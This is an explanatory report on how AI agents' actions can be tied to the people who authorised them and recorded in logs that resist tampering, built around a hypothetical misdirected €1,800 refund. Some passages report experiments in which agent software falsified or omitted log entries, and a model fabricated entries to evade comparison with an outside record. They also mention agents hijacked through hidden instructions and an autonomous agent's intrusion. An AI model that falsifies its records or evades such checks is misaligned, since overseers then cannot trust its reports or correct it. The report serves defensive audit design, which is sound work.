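SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for giving a running program a cryptographic identity. SPIRE is software that implements it. A SPIRE process on the same machine inspects the program, for example by checking which software image it came from, and compares the result with what an administrator has registered. If they match, SPIRE issues a certificate for a name such as `spiffe://helpdesk.example/refund-agent`. The certificate lasts an hour by default and SPIRE renews it automatically, so a stolen one soon expires.

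An IETF working group called WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is extending this approach to programs that call one another across several systems. Each WIMSE credential works only with a secret key that the program generates and keeps, so a thief who copied the credential from a log would also need the key.

Administrators usually register one name for a service and let all its copies share it, so a workload's identity seldom identifies a run.

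| Credential | What a valid one proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shared API key | The caller had the key | Who or what the caller was |
| SPIFFE certificate | The issuer recognised the program, and the caller holds the matching secret key | The run, the prompt and the person who authorised the action |
| WIMSE credential | The same, for calls that cross several systems | The same |
| OAuth token with an `act` claim | The authorisation server let this agent act for this person, within a scope and until a set time | Whether the person wanted this particular refund |

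### Tying the agent to a person

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes one token that identifies the user, another that identifies the agent, and a delegation token that links the two and limits what the agent may do. The design extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the sign-in standard built on OAuth, so websites could keep most of their existing systems.

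South and colleagues also propose translating permissions from ordinary language into access rules that software can enforce and an auditor can read. This is probably the hardest part. A manager might write, "Refund customers who send things back, but ask me about the expensive ones." Software could translate this into `refund.create` with a limit of €500. The rule is easy to check afterwards, but it omits the manager's obvious but unstated assumption that the money goes to the customer. The paper presents a framework and doesn't measure how often such translations go wrong.

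In a NIST concept paper on the same questions, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how agents could log their actions and intent in a verifiable, tamper-resistant way. They also asked how to ensure non-repudiation, meaning that nobody can later credibly deny an action, and how to bind the action to a person's authorisation. The proposed project covers agents inside an enterprise, where the organisation has more control, and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later. An embedded agent doesn't fit neatly into either group, since the retailer chose it but the vendor runs it.

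The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for a November conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now offers a summary of the comments and invites feedback on a rolling basis. NIST followed its August post with a second in October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The demonstration project was still being planned in November, so a retailer can't yet copy a tested NIST design.

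### An architecture for joining the records

The most detailed plan for linking records across companies is *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), by two engineers at Ericsson and the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT. They observe that a typical log records "payment executed" without connecting it to what the user wanted, who approved it or how the authority reached the agent. Their plan is meant to let an auditor establish all of this afterwards, and it does not cover real-time control of agents.

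Their architecture has no central observer. The user's side, the agent and the outside services each record their own behaviour, in four types of record:

| Type of record | What it captures | Example from the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, replies, instructions, approvals, refusals and dialogue between agents | The shopper's email |
| Action | An operation, recorded where it took effect | The payment service pays €1,800 |
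| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, with its scope and constraints | The triage agent passes the refund to the refund agent |
| Authorisation transition | The old permission, the new one, what triggered the change and who made it | The manager changes the refund limit |

Action records are boundary records, so the payment service would write the refund's action record. Delegation records are append-only, so a company can add itself to the chain but can't remove or reorder the parties before it. Authorisation transitions are a separate record type because an agent's permissions can change while it is working, for instance when a person approves a step or a token expires. An auditor can read the transitions in order to reconstruct what the agent was allowed to do at any moment.

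A shared set of details, the audit context, travels with each request and links the records. It contains a trace identifier for the whole workflow and a parent reference, which identifies the previous record. It also identifies the current actor and the party it acts for, lists the delegation chain, and can point to the permissions in force. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest sending the context in web request headers or inside the OAuth token. W3C Trace Context, a header that many monitoring tools already use, could serve as a basis, but it would need extensions for identity, delegation and permissions.

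The delegation chain appears twice in this scheme, once as nested `act` claims in the token and once as a plain list for tracing. The two could disagree, and Kühlewind and Birkholz leave a method for reconciling them to future specifications. The draft is also inconsistent about `sub`. When the user is a person, the text makes the user the `sub` of every token in a run, but the sample token puts the agent there, even though its delegation chain runs from `user-123` to `agent-42`. A payment service that followed the sample would record the agent as the source of its own authority. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe the field names and encodings as placeholders, and a final specification would have to settle whether `sub` identifies the user or the agent.

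Their security analysis assumes that auditors don't trust the agent and only partly trust the place where the records are stored. The draft therefore calls for an auditing service independent of the agent, optionally backed by attestation and a transparency log. A new option in the September version lets each agent keep its own store and send its records to the stores of the agents it deals with. This is simpler, but it places more trust in whoever runs the agent. The helpdesk company runs both agents in the refund case, so the retailer would want copies held elsewhere. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design can't deal with a service that refuses to record what happened, or with collusion among all the parties.

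All of this is a proposal in an IETF draft, which anyone can submit and which has no formal standing. The first version, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026), appeared in May. The revision of 7 September broadened the scope from AI agents to other complex software and will expire in March 2027 unless a newer version replaces it.

*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) is a request from supporters to the IETF for a session on forming a working group. The IETF declined it on 6 July, according to the record of the request. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that a session did take place at the November meeting in San Francisco, and that much of the discussion there concerned problems the internet standards community has worked on for decades.

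Other projects address overlapping parts of the problem. *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) defines a record for each session, alerts, and an evidence package for regulators, all of which depend on two companion drafts. *Agent Identity Architecture* (2026) aims to connect an agent's actions to a responsible person without a global identifier that would let others track the agent across settings. W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026) record a demonstration of MCPI, Vouched's framework for issuing delegation credentials and generating audit trails. If the helpdesk company adopted one of these and the payment service another, the retailer would still have to join the records by hand.

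Existing tools are also weakest when delegation crosses between companies. Reece (2026) argues in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* that current token mechanisms assume a single trust domain (systems under a common administration) and only a few steps of delegation. Sweeney (2026), an engineer who commented on the May proposal, asked how a delegation chain should work if one link uses a cookie or an API key. Such mixed chains may be normal for some years, and the September version of the proposal still bases delegation on OAuth.

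### The refund, joined across four companies

Suppose that all four companies kept records of this kind for the camera refund. The retailer stores its refund limits in its own permissions system, and the helpdesk company's software reads the limit at the start of each run. In shortened form, with each company's own times converted to the retailer's time zone, the records are:

```
RETAILER
auth-1  09:15:00.0  refund limit without approval: EUR 500 -> EUR 2000
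                    changed by manager-17
int-1   14:02:01.0  trace T-5521
                    email from shopper
auth-2  14:02:09.0  refund limit without approval: EUR 2000 -> EUR 500
                    changed by manager-17

HELPDESK COMPANY
del-1   14:02:03.0  trace T-5521, parent int-1
                    triage-agent -> refund-agent
                    scope refund.create, expires 14:07:03
mod-2   14:02:07.0  trace T-5521, parent del-1
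                    model call, provider's request number r-901
                    output: refund EUR 1800.00 to ...4471
ins-1   14:02:10.2  trace T-5521, parent mod-2
                    refund instruction sent; limit taken from auth-1
                    reply received 14:02:11.0

MODEL PROVIDER
r-901   14:02:07.1  model-a-0826, 9412 tokens in, 61 tokens out

PAYMENT SERVICE
act-1   14:02:06.1  trace T-5521, parent ins-1
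                    refund.create EUR 1800.00 to ...4471
                    actor refund-agent, on behalf of manager-17
```

A reviewer would start from the payment, `act-1`, and follow the parent references back through the instruction, the model call and the delegation to the shopper's email. The model provider's entry has no trace identifier because the vendor didn't send one, but the reviewer can still connect it using the provider's request number, which the vendor stored. The entry contains no text because the provider keeps only billing data.

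The two changes to the refund limit also lack a trace identifier, but for a different reason. The manager changed a setting for all refunds, and made the first change almost five hours before this run began. A search for `T-5521` would therefore miss both changes. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe the transitions of a single run, so a company using their design would need some way to include standing rules such as the refund limit. In the example, the vendor's note that it took the limit from `auth-1` provides the missing link.

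The reviewer can establish what the agent was allowed to do when it paid. Its delegation covered refunds and had almost five minutes left. The vendor's software had read a limit of €2,000, so it didn't ask for approval. But the manager had restored the €500 limit at 14:02:09.0, 1.2 seconds before the instruction left. If the clocks agree, this refund needed an approval that nobody gave, because the software was using an out-of-date limit. The retailer and the vendor can fix this fault by making the software check the limit again immediately before it pays.

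Without the helpdesk company's records, the email and the payment still share a trace identifier, so the reviewer knows that one led to the other. The payment's parent, `ins-1`, no longer exists, which proves that a record is missing. If the payment service stored the token, the `act` claims still show that the triage agent was involved. But the reviewer can't tell where the number 4471 came from or which limit the software had read, and can't match `r-901` to this refund, because only the vendor's record contained that number.

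Losing any other company's records does less damage to this reconstruction:

| Missing records | What the reviewer loses | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | The restored €500 limit, so the refund appears to have been permitted; the original email | The vendor's account of the email and the limit |
| Model provider | Outside confirmation that the call took place and which model answered | The vendor's record of the call |
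| Payment service | Independent proof of which account received the money | The vendor's record of the instruction and the reply |

In each of these cases the reviewer has to rely on an unverified claim by the vendor. If the vendor's and the retailer's interests conflict, that reliance may matter more than the number of missing fields.

### Clocks and broken identifiers

The payment service's record puts the payment at 14:02:06.1, about four seconds before the vendor sent the instruction. If the records were sorted by time, the refund would seem to have happened before the model decided to make it. The parent reference shows the real order, so the payment service's clock must be slow.

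The reviewer can also estimate how far behind the payment service's clock was. The service must have received the instruction between 14:02:10.2, when the vendor sent it, and 14:02:11.0, when the vendor got a reply, so its clock was between 4.1 and 4.9 seconds behind the vendor's.

Parent references don't show whether the limit changed before or after the payment, because neither event led to the other. The reviewer can order them only by using the companies' clocks. If the retailer's clock was less than 1.2 seconds behind the vendor's, the manager restored the limit before the payment. If it was more than 2 seconds behind, she restored it afterwards and the refund needed no approval. Between those values, the reviewer can't tell which happened first. Companies can avoid this uncertainty by regularly recording how far their clocks differ, or by having the payment service check the limit itself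 and store the version it used.

Identifiers can also fail to carry over from one system to the next. For example, the vendor's software might place outgoing refunds in a queue, and the program that empties the queue might start a new trace for each one. The payment service would then receive the new trace ID `T-5522` and a parent ID that doesn't appear in the first trace. Both traces would look complete, and the reviewer would have to match them by time and amount.

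This might work for a single retailer. At 40,000 runs a month, a new run starts about every 65 seconds on average. If runs arrive at random, the chance that another starts in the same ten seconds is about one in seven, and it would probably involve a different amount. But if the vendor uses one login for 5,000 retailers of that size, about 770 runs start in the same ten seconds. Matching would also fail for a single retailer if many shoppers returned the same camera during a sale.

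Even when a trace identifier arrives, it doesn't prove which run made the payment, because the payment service copies whatever the caller sends. A faulty or hostile program could attach a payment to somebody else's run. Putting the identifier inside a signed token would prevent outsiders from changing it, but the party that requested the token could still have supplied the wrong identifier.

### What the Model Context Protocol carries

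Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so it would be a natural place to carry these identifiers. In the November 2025 version of the specification, each request has a number that matches it to its reply. That number is unique only within a session, so it can't link the records of all four companies. An agent's software also gives its name and version when it connects, but the tool provider can't check them through the protocol.

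MCP messages have an optional metadata field that can hold a trace identifier. Tracing works only if the vendor sends the identifier and the payment service stores it, but the protocol requires neither. The specification recommends that the agent's software log its tool use for auditing, but it doesn't define what the log should contain or how long to keep it.

Authorisation in MCP is optional too. When companies use it over the internet, it follows the OAuth 2.1 draft, as Booth and colleagues note. The specification forbids a tool's server from passing the token it received to another service, which is sensible because a token meant for one service shouldn't give access to another. But if the payment service then calls a bank, it needs a new token, and the delegation chain continues only if somebody has set up token exchange between them.

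MCP's elicitation feature lets a tool's server ask the user for more information during a task. The payment service might ask a helpdesk employee, "Send to the account ending in 4471?" If she said yes, her answer would be important evidence, but MCP leaves it to implementers to record who answered and what was on the screen. NIST's August post adds that a server could misuse elicitation to collect a user's password, after which the agent could impersonate the user. The MCP specification warns against using elicitation for sensitive information.

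### A valid chain and a wrong payment

Engineers and regulators often treat identity as the basis of accountability, with good reason. If the retailer knows which agent made a payment and who authorised it, it can withdraw the permission, find other affected refunds and identify which company to contact. It can't reliably do any of this with only a shared login.

But every link in the camera refund's delegation chain is valid. The manager allowed the platform to make refunds, the authorisation server issued the tokens properly and the refund agent used its own identity. Even if she had left the limit at €2,000, so that the amount needed no approval, the money would still have gone to a stranger. The chain proves that the manager gave the agent authority to make refunds, but not that she wanted this one, since she would have expected the shopper to be paid.

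Kühlewind and Birkholz try to narrow this gap by recording what the user asked for. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that she can't cancel. Identity records would name all three agents, but to find out which one was at fault, an auditor would have to compare the request each agent received with the one it passed on. The first agent may have left out the word "cheap" when it contacted the second, for example.

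That comparison works when the user has expressed the relevant wish. The retailer's policy may be only "refund returned goods", and a signed copy would prove who wrote it but not what the author would have wanted if the thread contained two account numbers. It may also be unclear whose wishes count. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* notes that an agent can act for several parties within one task. In the architecture by Kühlewind and Birkholz, the user is whoever the agent acts for, which here is the retailer. The shopper started the run and lost the money, but she isn't in the delegation chain, which would look the same if a fraudster had written the email.

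An employee's approval of a payment may not show what the retailer wanted, because the employee may only have wanted the prompt to go away. NIST warned in its August post that people who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" by reflex. Attackers already exploit this habit by sending someone sign-in prompts until the person accepts one. SpruceID, a digital identity company, recommended in its comments to NIST that requests for extra authority make sense out of context so that someone can review them later. For the refund, this would mean showing the employee the account number, where the agent found it and the account that paid for the camera.

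The retailer could also state more of its intent in the permission itself. If the token had allowed refunds only to the account that made the original payment, the payment service could have compared the two account numbers and refused. This wouldn't work for every refund, since some shoppers close their accounts before the money arrives. Those cases could go to an employee, who might read each request because there would be few of them.

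## Protecting records against alteration and omission

The reconstruction of the camera refund relied on every company's records without verifying them. The helpdesk company holds the most important ones, and it may have to repay the €1,800 if they show that its own prompt edit caused the mistake. An employee with access to the database could change one entry without leaving any sign in an ordinary log.

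A coding agent that can run any command on a machine can usually edit its own log if the log is stored there. An attacker who takes control of the agent through hidden instructions can do the same. The experts who advised Pustozerova and colleagues warned that attackers may target the reporting systems.

Reviewers often miss a careful edit when they read a log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed one passage in each of 115 logs from coding agents, then showed people and models the altered and original versions separately. Three people read each log, and their majority vote flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% and 5%, respectively. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered logs but also 42% of the originals. Reviewers therefore need a mechanical check, but agent software seldom supports one. None of the 16 frameworks that Dai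 and colleagues audited kept a record that an outsider could verify without trusting the software that wrote it.

### Four properties of a trustworthy record

A vendor that calls its log "tamper-proof" could mean any of four properties. Integrity means nobody has changed a record since its author wrote it. Authenticity means the record comes from the party it names as its author. Time of existence means the record existed by a certain moment, such as before a customer complained. Completeness means every event of the relevant kind has a record.

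A log can have some of these properties without the others. If an employee writes a false entry three weeks late and the company signs it, the entry has integrity and authenticity, but its date is wrong. A log whose entries are all authentic, unaltered and recorded on time may still omit a second refund. A record can have all four properties and still be false, because the software that wrote it may have misread the account number.

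### Hash chains

A hash, or fingerprint, changes completely if one character of the data changes. In a hash chain, each hash also covers the one before it:

`h_i = H(h_{i-1} || r_i)`

Here `r_i` is the record at position i, `H` is a hash function such as SHA-256, `||` means joining two pieces of data end to end, and `h_0` is a fixed starting value. Three records from the refund might look like this, with invented hashes of four characters:

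```

h0 = 0000
r1  14:02:07  model call, standing prompt v88   h1 = H(h0 || r1) = 3fa1
r2  14:02:10  refund EUR 1800.00 to ...4471     h2 = H(h1 || r2) = 9c07
r3  14:02:11  payment service replied "ok"      h3 = H(h2 || r3) = b25e
```

Suppose version 88 of the prompt contains the 13:40 edit, and an employee of the helpdesk company changes `r1` to "v87" to hide it. A reviewer who recomputes the first hash gets `71d4` instead of `3fa1`, which shows that somebody has altered the record. If the employee also replaces `h1` with `71d4`, the check fails at the second record, because the stored `h2` depends on `3fa1`.

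But an employee who controls the whole chain can recompute every hash in it, which takes a computer only seconds even for a million records. The new chain might end in `e810` instead of `b25e`, and all its links would be valid. The reviewer can detect the change only if someone outside the company has kept `b25e`. The employee could also delete `r3` without recomputing anything, since the first two records form a valid chain by themselves.

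### Signatures and timestamps

A digital signature ties a record to whoever holds a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The helpdesk company can sign the "v87" version as easily as the original, so its signature alone doesn't prevent the edit. But once the retailer has a signed copy of the original, the company can't deny having issued it, and two conflicting signed versions prove that the company changed its account. The payment service's signature protects the payment record better, because the helpdesk company doesn't have the service's key.

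An outside timestamping service can prove that a record existed at a given time. The helpdesk company sends it the latest hash, `b25e`, and the service returns that hash with the current time, signed with the service's key. If this happens at 14:05, an employee who edits the log that evening can't get a 14:05 timestamp for the new hash, `e810`. An edit at 14:04 would still go unnoticed, so the interval between timestamps limits how long an employee has to change a record undetected.

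A timestamp doesn't stop a company from equivocating, which means keeping two versions of its log from the start, getting timestamps for both, and later producing whichever one suits it. This can be prevented only if everyone who relies on the log can see that there is only one version.

Someone who steals a signing key can use it to sign false records with old dates. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes judging such records by when a public log accepted them, not by the dates written in them.

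### Merkle trees

A customer of a large vendor can't download every customer's records to check its own, but a Merkle tree lets it check one record with very little data. The vendor hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then keeps pairing and hashing the results until one hash remains. This hash, called the root, depends on every record in the tree.

Suppose the tree has eight records and the refund is the third. An inclusion proof for it contains three hashes: the hash of record 4, the combined hash of records 1 and 2, and the combined hash of records 5 to 8. The retailer hashes its own copy of record 3, combines the result with these three in order, and should get the published root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. With 1,048,576 (2²⁰) records, the proof needs 20 hashes. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the proof is 640 bytes.

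A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown since the last check. If the retailer saved the root when the log had four records, and the log now has eight, the retailer needs just one more hash, covering records 5 to 8. Combining the saved root with that hash should give the new root. If anyone has altered, removed or reordered the first four records, the result won't match.

The retailer still has to know that other people received the same root. It can compare roots with them or rely on witnesses, independent parties that check each new root against the previous one and sign it. An individual draft at the IETF applies this arrangement to agents' event logs and treats the registry that keeps them as untrusted.

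### SCITT and remote attestation

The IETF has standardised a service of this kind under the name SCITT, for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, set out how it works. In the refund case, the steps would be:

1. The helpdesk company signs a statement about the record. The statement can contain only the record's hash, which keeps the shopper's details out of the log.
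2. The transparency service checks the signature and applies its published registration policy.
3. The service adds the statement to an append-only log.
4. The service returns a signed receipt containing an inclusion proof.

The retailer can check the receipt without contacting the service, and an auditor with access can replay the whole log to check the service. A receipt proves that the company registered this statement. However, Birkholz and colleagues warn that the statement may be false and that a company can choose which statements to register. If the helpdesk company registered "v87" the day after the refund, it would still get a valid receipt, though the late registration would look suspicious.

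The standard, RFC 9943, was published in June 2026 and describes software supply chains, not agents. Two companion specifications are unfinished. One is with the editors and the other is due before the steering group on 17 December 2026, according to the IETF working group's document list, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*.

Remote attestation provides evidence of the environment that produced a record. The IETF's architecture for it is RATS (Remote ATtestation procedureS). Some processors can run a program in an isolated area that even the machine's administrator can't alter. As the program loads, the processor hashes it and signs a report of the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The retailer, or a verifier it trusts, compares the hash with that of an approved build. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*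 (2026) notes that the strength of this evidence depends on the processor's design, an up-to-date list of approved hashes, and trust in the manufacturer.

Attestation could show that an unmodified build of the recording software wrote the refund entry. It wouldn't reveal the prompt edit unless the helpdesk company included the prompt in the hashed material. According to Kuehlewind and Birkholz, attestation shows whether a record is authentic, and a transparency log shows whether it existed as claimed. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) combines RATS with packages of evidence about agents' actions.

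| Method | Integrity | Authenticity | Time of existence | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain that the vendor keeps | Only against people who can't recompute it | No | No | No |
| Vendor's signature | Against outsiders, and against the vendor once the customer has a copy | Yes | No | No |
| Outside timestamp on the latest hash | From the timestamp onwards | No | Yes | No |
| SCITT transparency service | From registration onwards | Yes, through the signature | Yes | Only for registered entries |
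| Remote attestation | While the program runs | The program that wrote the record | No | Only if every action has to pass through that program |
| Second record by another party | Reveals differences | Depends on the other party | Depends on its clock | For events that both can see |

### Agent Flight Recorder and Halo-record

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines several of these methods in a prototype. For each action, the prototype records what the model proposed, which rules the software checked, who approved the action, what ran and what changed. It also records the sources the agent consulted, the code versions and the delegation. It omits the reasoning trace, partly because model providers may prohibit logging it.

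The recorder links these events in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree from each batch of 100. It then hashes the tree's root together with the previous batch's result and publishes the new 32-byte value on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain. The events stay off the blockchain and can be encrypted, each with its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive just three keys. But the keys for a batch all derive from one batch key, so a court that obtained that key could decrypt the whole batch.

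Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for plain logging, so the protection added about 27. Roughly one event in a hundred took up to 30 milliseconds because the software was closing a batch. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. On five real traces from a coding agent, totaling 38 events, the full system added about 14 microseconds to plain logging.

Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing the batches for 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain but $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. The retailer's 40,000 runs a month, with two tool calls each, would cost under $2 a month on the cheaper network. At that rate, a batch of 100 events would take about 54 minutes to fill. Until then, someone who controlled the machine could rewrite the records in the batch, so a small customer would need smaller batches or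 a limit on how long each stays open.

To test the prototype, the researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The hash chain alone caught edits and deletions at nine of them. It missed the last event because each entry stores only the hash of the one before it. With the Merkle trees added, the prototype caught all ten. A second, internally valid version of the log passed every check except comparison with the published values, which exposed it each time. There were no false alarms. These results all follow from the mathematics, so the tests mainly confirm that the prototype implements it correctly. The researchers didn't compare the prototype with signed logs or timestamping services.

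Halo-record, an open-source package by Brian Kuan, is designed for customers who, like the retailer, want to check a log that the vendor runs. The vendor adds the package to its agent, and each action becomes one line in a hash-chained file that the customer can verify without a key or an account. According to its documentation, halo-record replaces tool arguments with a hash and a redacted summary. The retailer might be unable to read the number 4471 there, but if it got the exact arguments from elsewhere, it could check them against the hash. Agent Flight Recorder can keep the original arguments in encrypted form.

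The documentation describes the log as one "the vendor runs but cannot edit". That is true only if someone outside the vendor regularly stores a checkpoint containing the number of records and the latest hash. Otherwise, the vendor could edit its file and rebuild the chain. Readers raised this problem when Kuan announced the package on Hacker News in July 2026, in *Show HN*. Kuan agreed that the protection comes from publishing the checkpoints, and added that a customer would notice if one didn't arrive.

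Kuan hopes to fund the project by running a witness service that stores the checkpoints. Zorz (2026), in *Halo-record*, quotes him as saying that most adopters so far are engineers and security researchers trying out the tool. No one seems to have published an independent evaluation of either tool. The Hacker News readers criticised Halo-record's design but didn't report testing it, and Bindschaedler and colleagues ran all the published tests of their system.

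### Events that nobody logged

If an agent sends a second refund and nothing logs it, there is no record to hash, sign or register. Bindschaedler and colleagues accordingly say that their system isn't designed to ensure completeness.

Zhao and colleagues prove that this limit applies to any log that the audited party writes alone. Applied to refunds, their argument compares two possible histories. In one, the agent makes two refunds, and a person approved both. In the other, it also makes a third without approval and leaves it out of the log. The log is the same in both, including every hash and signature, so nobody can tell the histories apart by reading it. In their teaching case about a firm's email agent, the agent's log contains three emails and passes every check, but the mail gateway delivered four from the same account. The gateway's record shows that the fourth email went out, but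 not whether the agent or a person using its account sent it.

Dai and colleagues demonstrated the same limit in practice. They gave a coding tool a hash chain and made the tool falsify its log as it ran. In 14 runs the tool left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

Omissions also happen without dishonesty. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used research tool, without modifying it. On 19 of 28 runs with one model, SWE-agent rejected a reply from the model, usually because the reply contained several tool calls at once, and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 9.66% of records were lost without an error message when two programs wrote to one log at the same time, and 31.32% when eight did. Agent Flight Recorder avoids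 this by sending all entries through a single writer.

Sequence numbers can reveal a lost record if each program takes a number before it writes. They don't reveal an event that the software never tried to log, because it took no number, or a missing final entry, because no later number follows it. Numbers issued by another party give stronger protection. The retailer's authorisation server could issue a numbered permission for each refund, and the payment service could refuse any refund without one. If the payment service had used permission 318 and the agent's log skipped from 317 to 319, the reviewer would know which record to ask for.

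### Recording outside the agent's reach

A recorder that the agent can't modify or bypass is a better defence. Dai and colleagues recorded the agent's traffic with the model and its actions on the machine, because the agent's software can't avoid either point. They then compared this outside record with the agent's own log. An event found only in the outside record had been omitted from the log, and an event found only in the log had been fabricated or edited.

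The strictest test used comparison rules that were all fixed before the runs began. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 untouched logs. It flagged 15 of those logs correctly, because SWE-agent had dropped calls from them. An earlier test found 109 of 115 alterations, but with the exceptions chosen in advance it also flagged 37 of 115 clean logs, mostly because a run's final tool output never returns to the model. Exceptions added afterwards reduced the 37 to one, so the later test is better evidence.

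The researchers also asked a model that knew the rules to fabricate entries that would pass. Newly written text failed in all 65 attempts, but reusing a genuine sentence from the log worked in all 35. A stricter rule, which let each event in the outside record match only one log entry, stopped 50 further attempts. The experiments used coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so they don't show how well the method would work on a busy helpdesk.

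The helpdesk company would run such a recorder itself, so the recorder would protect the log from a faulty agent but not from the company, which could rewrite both records. Dai and colleagues therefore retrieved the model provider's copies of 708 calls and found that they matched the outside record byte for byte. Many vendors, however, have negotiated for the provider to keep no copies. As a compromise, a provider could keep only a hash of each request and reply. The retailer could then check the helpdesk company's copy of the prompt without the provider storing the shopper's email.

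Boundary records from the payment service are the most useful check on the payment, and the retailer can obtain them without the helpdesk company's help. Figuera's proposed protocol, Sello, would make this kind of access routine. Each service that an agent calls would sign a receipt for the call, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a transparency log. The owner could then collect the receipts without relying on the agent or the company that runs it.

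Boundary records cover only exchanges with outside services. If the agent saved a false note about the shopper's account, or the helpdesk company edited a prompt, no outside service would have a record of it. Figuera also admits that services currently have no reason to issue receipts.

### Collusion and refusal to log

If the helpdesk company and the payment service agreed to hide the camera refund, they could produce two matching sets of records without it, and any hashes, signatures and receipts made afterwards would be valid. Sello would also fail, because it needs at least one honest service among those the agent called. But the retailer's bank balance would still be €1,800 lower, the receiving bank would have an entry for the account ending in 4471, and the shopper would still be waiting for her money. The retailer could prove that the payment happened, but probably not why, because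 only the helpdesk company had the prompt and the full input.

A refusal to log is easier to deal with, because the retailer can make logging a condition of acting. Birkholz and colleagues advise against accepting statements that have no receipt from a trusted service. The payment service could likewise reject any refund instruction that arrived without proof of registration, but then an outage at the transparency service would stop all refunds. Agent Flight Recorder makes the opposite choice and lets actions continue when the blockchain is unavailable. A retailer might reasonably require a receipt for an €1,800 refund but not for a €15 one.

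If the payment service refuses to keep usable records, the retailer can switch to another service or accept that nobody can check some claims about its refunds.

### Shared ledgers or write-once storage

Write-once storage prevents a file from being overwritten or deleted until a set date. Bindschaedler and colleagues, who designed their system around a public blockchain, say that hash chains on write-once storage are enough for a company's internal audits. They add that two companies that have already agreed on an auditor may do better with a transparency log or timestamping service. They reserve the blockchain for parties that haven't agreed on anyone to trust.

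The retailer and the helpdesk company have a contract, so they can agree in advance on how to protect the records. Every minute, the company could sign its latest hash and send it to the retailer, which could keep it in its own write-once storage. The hashes would take up about 17 MB a year, plus the signatures. The company couldn't then rewrite older records unnoticed, and the retailer couldn't invent a hash because it couldn't produce the company's signature. A blockchain would add cost and complexity here with little extra protection. It would be more useful in a dispute between parties without a contract, such as the retailer and the maker of a shopper's own agent.

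A ledger that contains only hashes also can't restore a lost record. Zorz quotes Kuan on an autonomous agent's intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. The agent took roughly 17,600 actions over five days, and investigators could retrieve only some of its logs. Hashes would have let them check the surviving logs but not recover the missing ones. In addition to the hashes, the retailer should therefore keep the records of consequential actions in write-once storage, although this makes personal data harder to erase.

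Shared ledgers also work only if the companies use compatible records. *Agent Action Receipts* (2026), an individual IETF draft, lists several other drafts that define their own formats for chaining or signing agents' records. Until one format is widely adopted, a retailer with two vendors may need a separate program to verify each vendor's logs.

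## Laws that require logs and set how long they are kept

Laws can require vendors to create records and keep them until somebody asks for them. A hash chain can show that nobody has changed a record, but it can't impose those duties. The EU AI Act, the broadest of these laws, requires logs from AI systems it classes as high-risk, though its logging duties don't apply yet. Older rules for brokers, banks, hospitals and employers already cover many agents, because they apply to an order, a payment or a job application whether a person or a program handled it.

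### The AI Act's logging articles

The Act places most of its duties on two parties, the provider and the deployer. The provider is the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. For an embedded agent, this is normally the platform vendor, not the company that supplies the language model. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as the retailer. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the logging articles but did not change their wording. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes the amendment's changes.

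Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, but nobody has to keep every entry for that long. The logs have to help identify situations that may lead to a risk or a substantial modification, support monitoring of the system after its sale, and let the deployer monitor how it operates.

The article sets minimum log fields only for systems that use faces or other physical features to identify people at a distance. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For any other high-risk system, including an agent, the provider has to work out which events are relevant.

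Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe, where relevant, how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs. If Article 13 applied to the refund agent, the vendor would have to tell the retailer how to interpret an entry such as `svc-helpdesk`.

Articles 19 and 26(6) of the EU AI Act require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other EU or national law, especially data protection law, can set a different period. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

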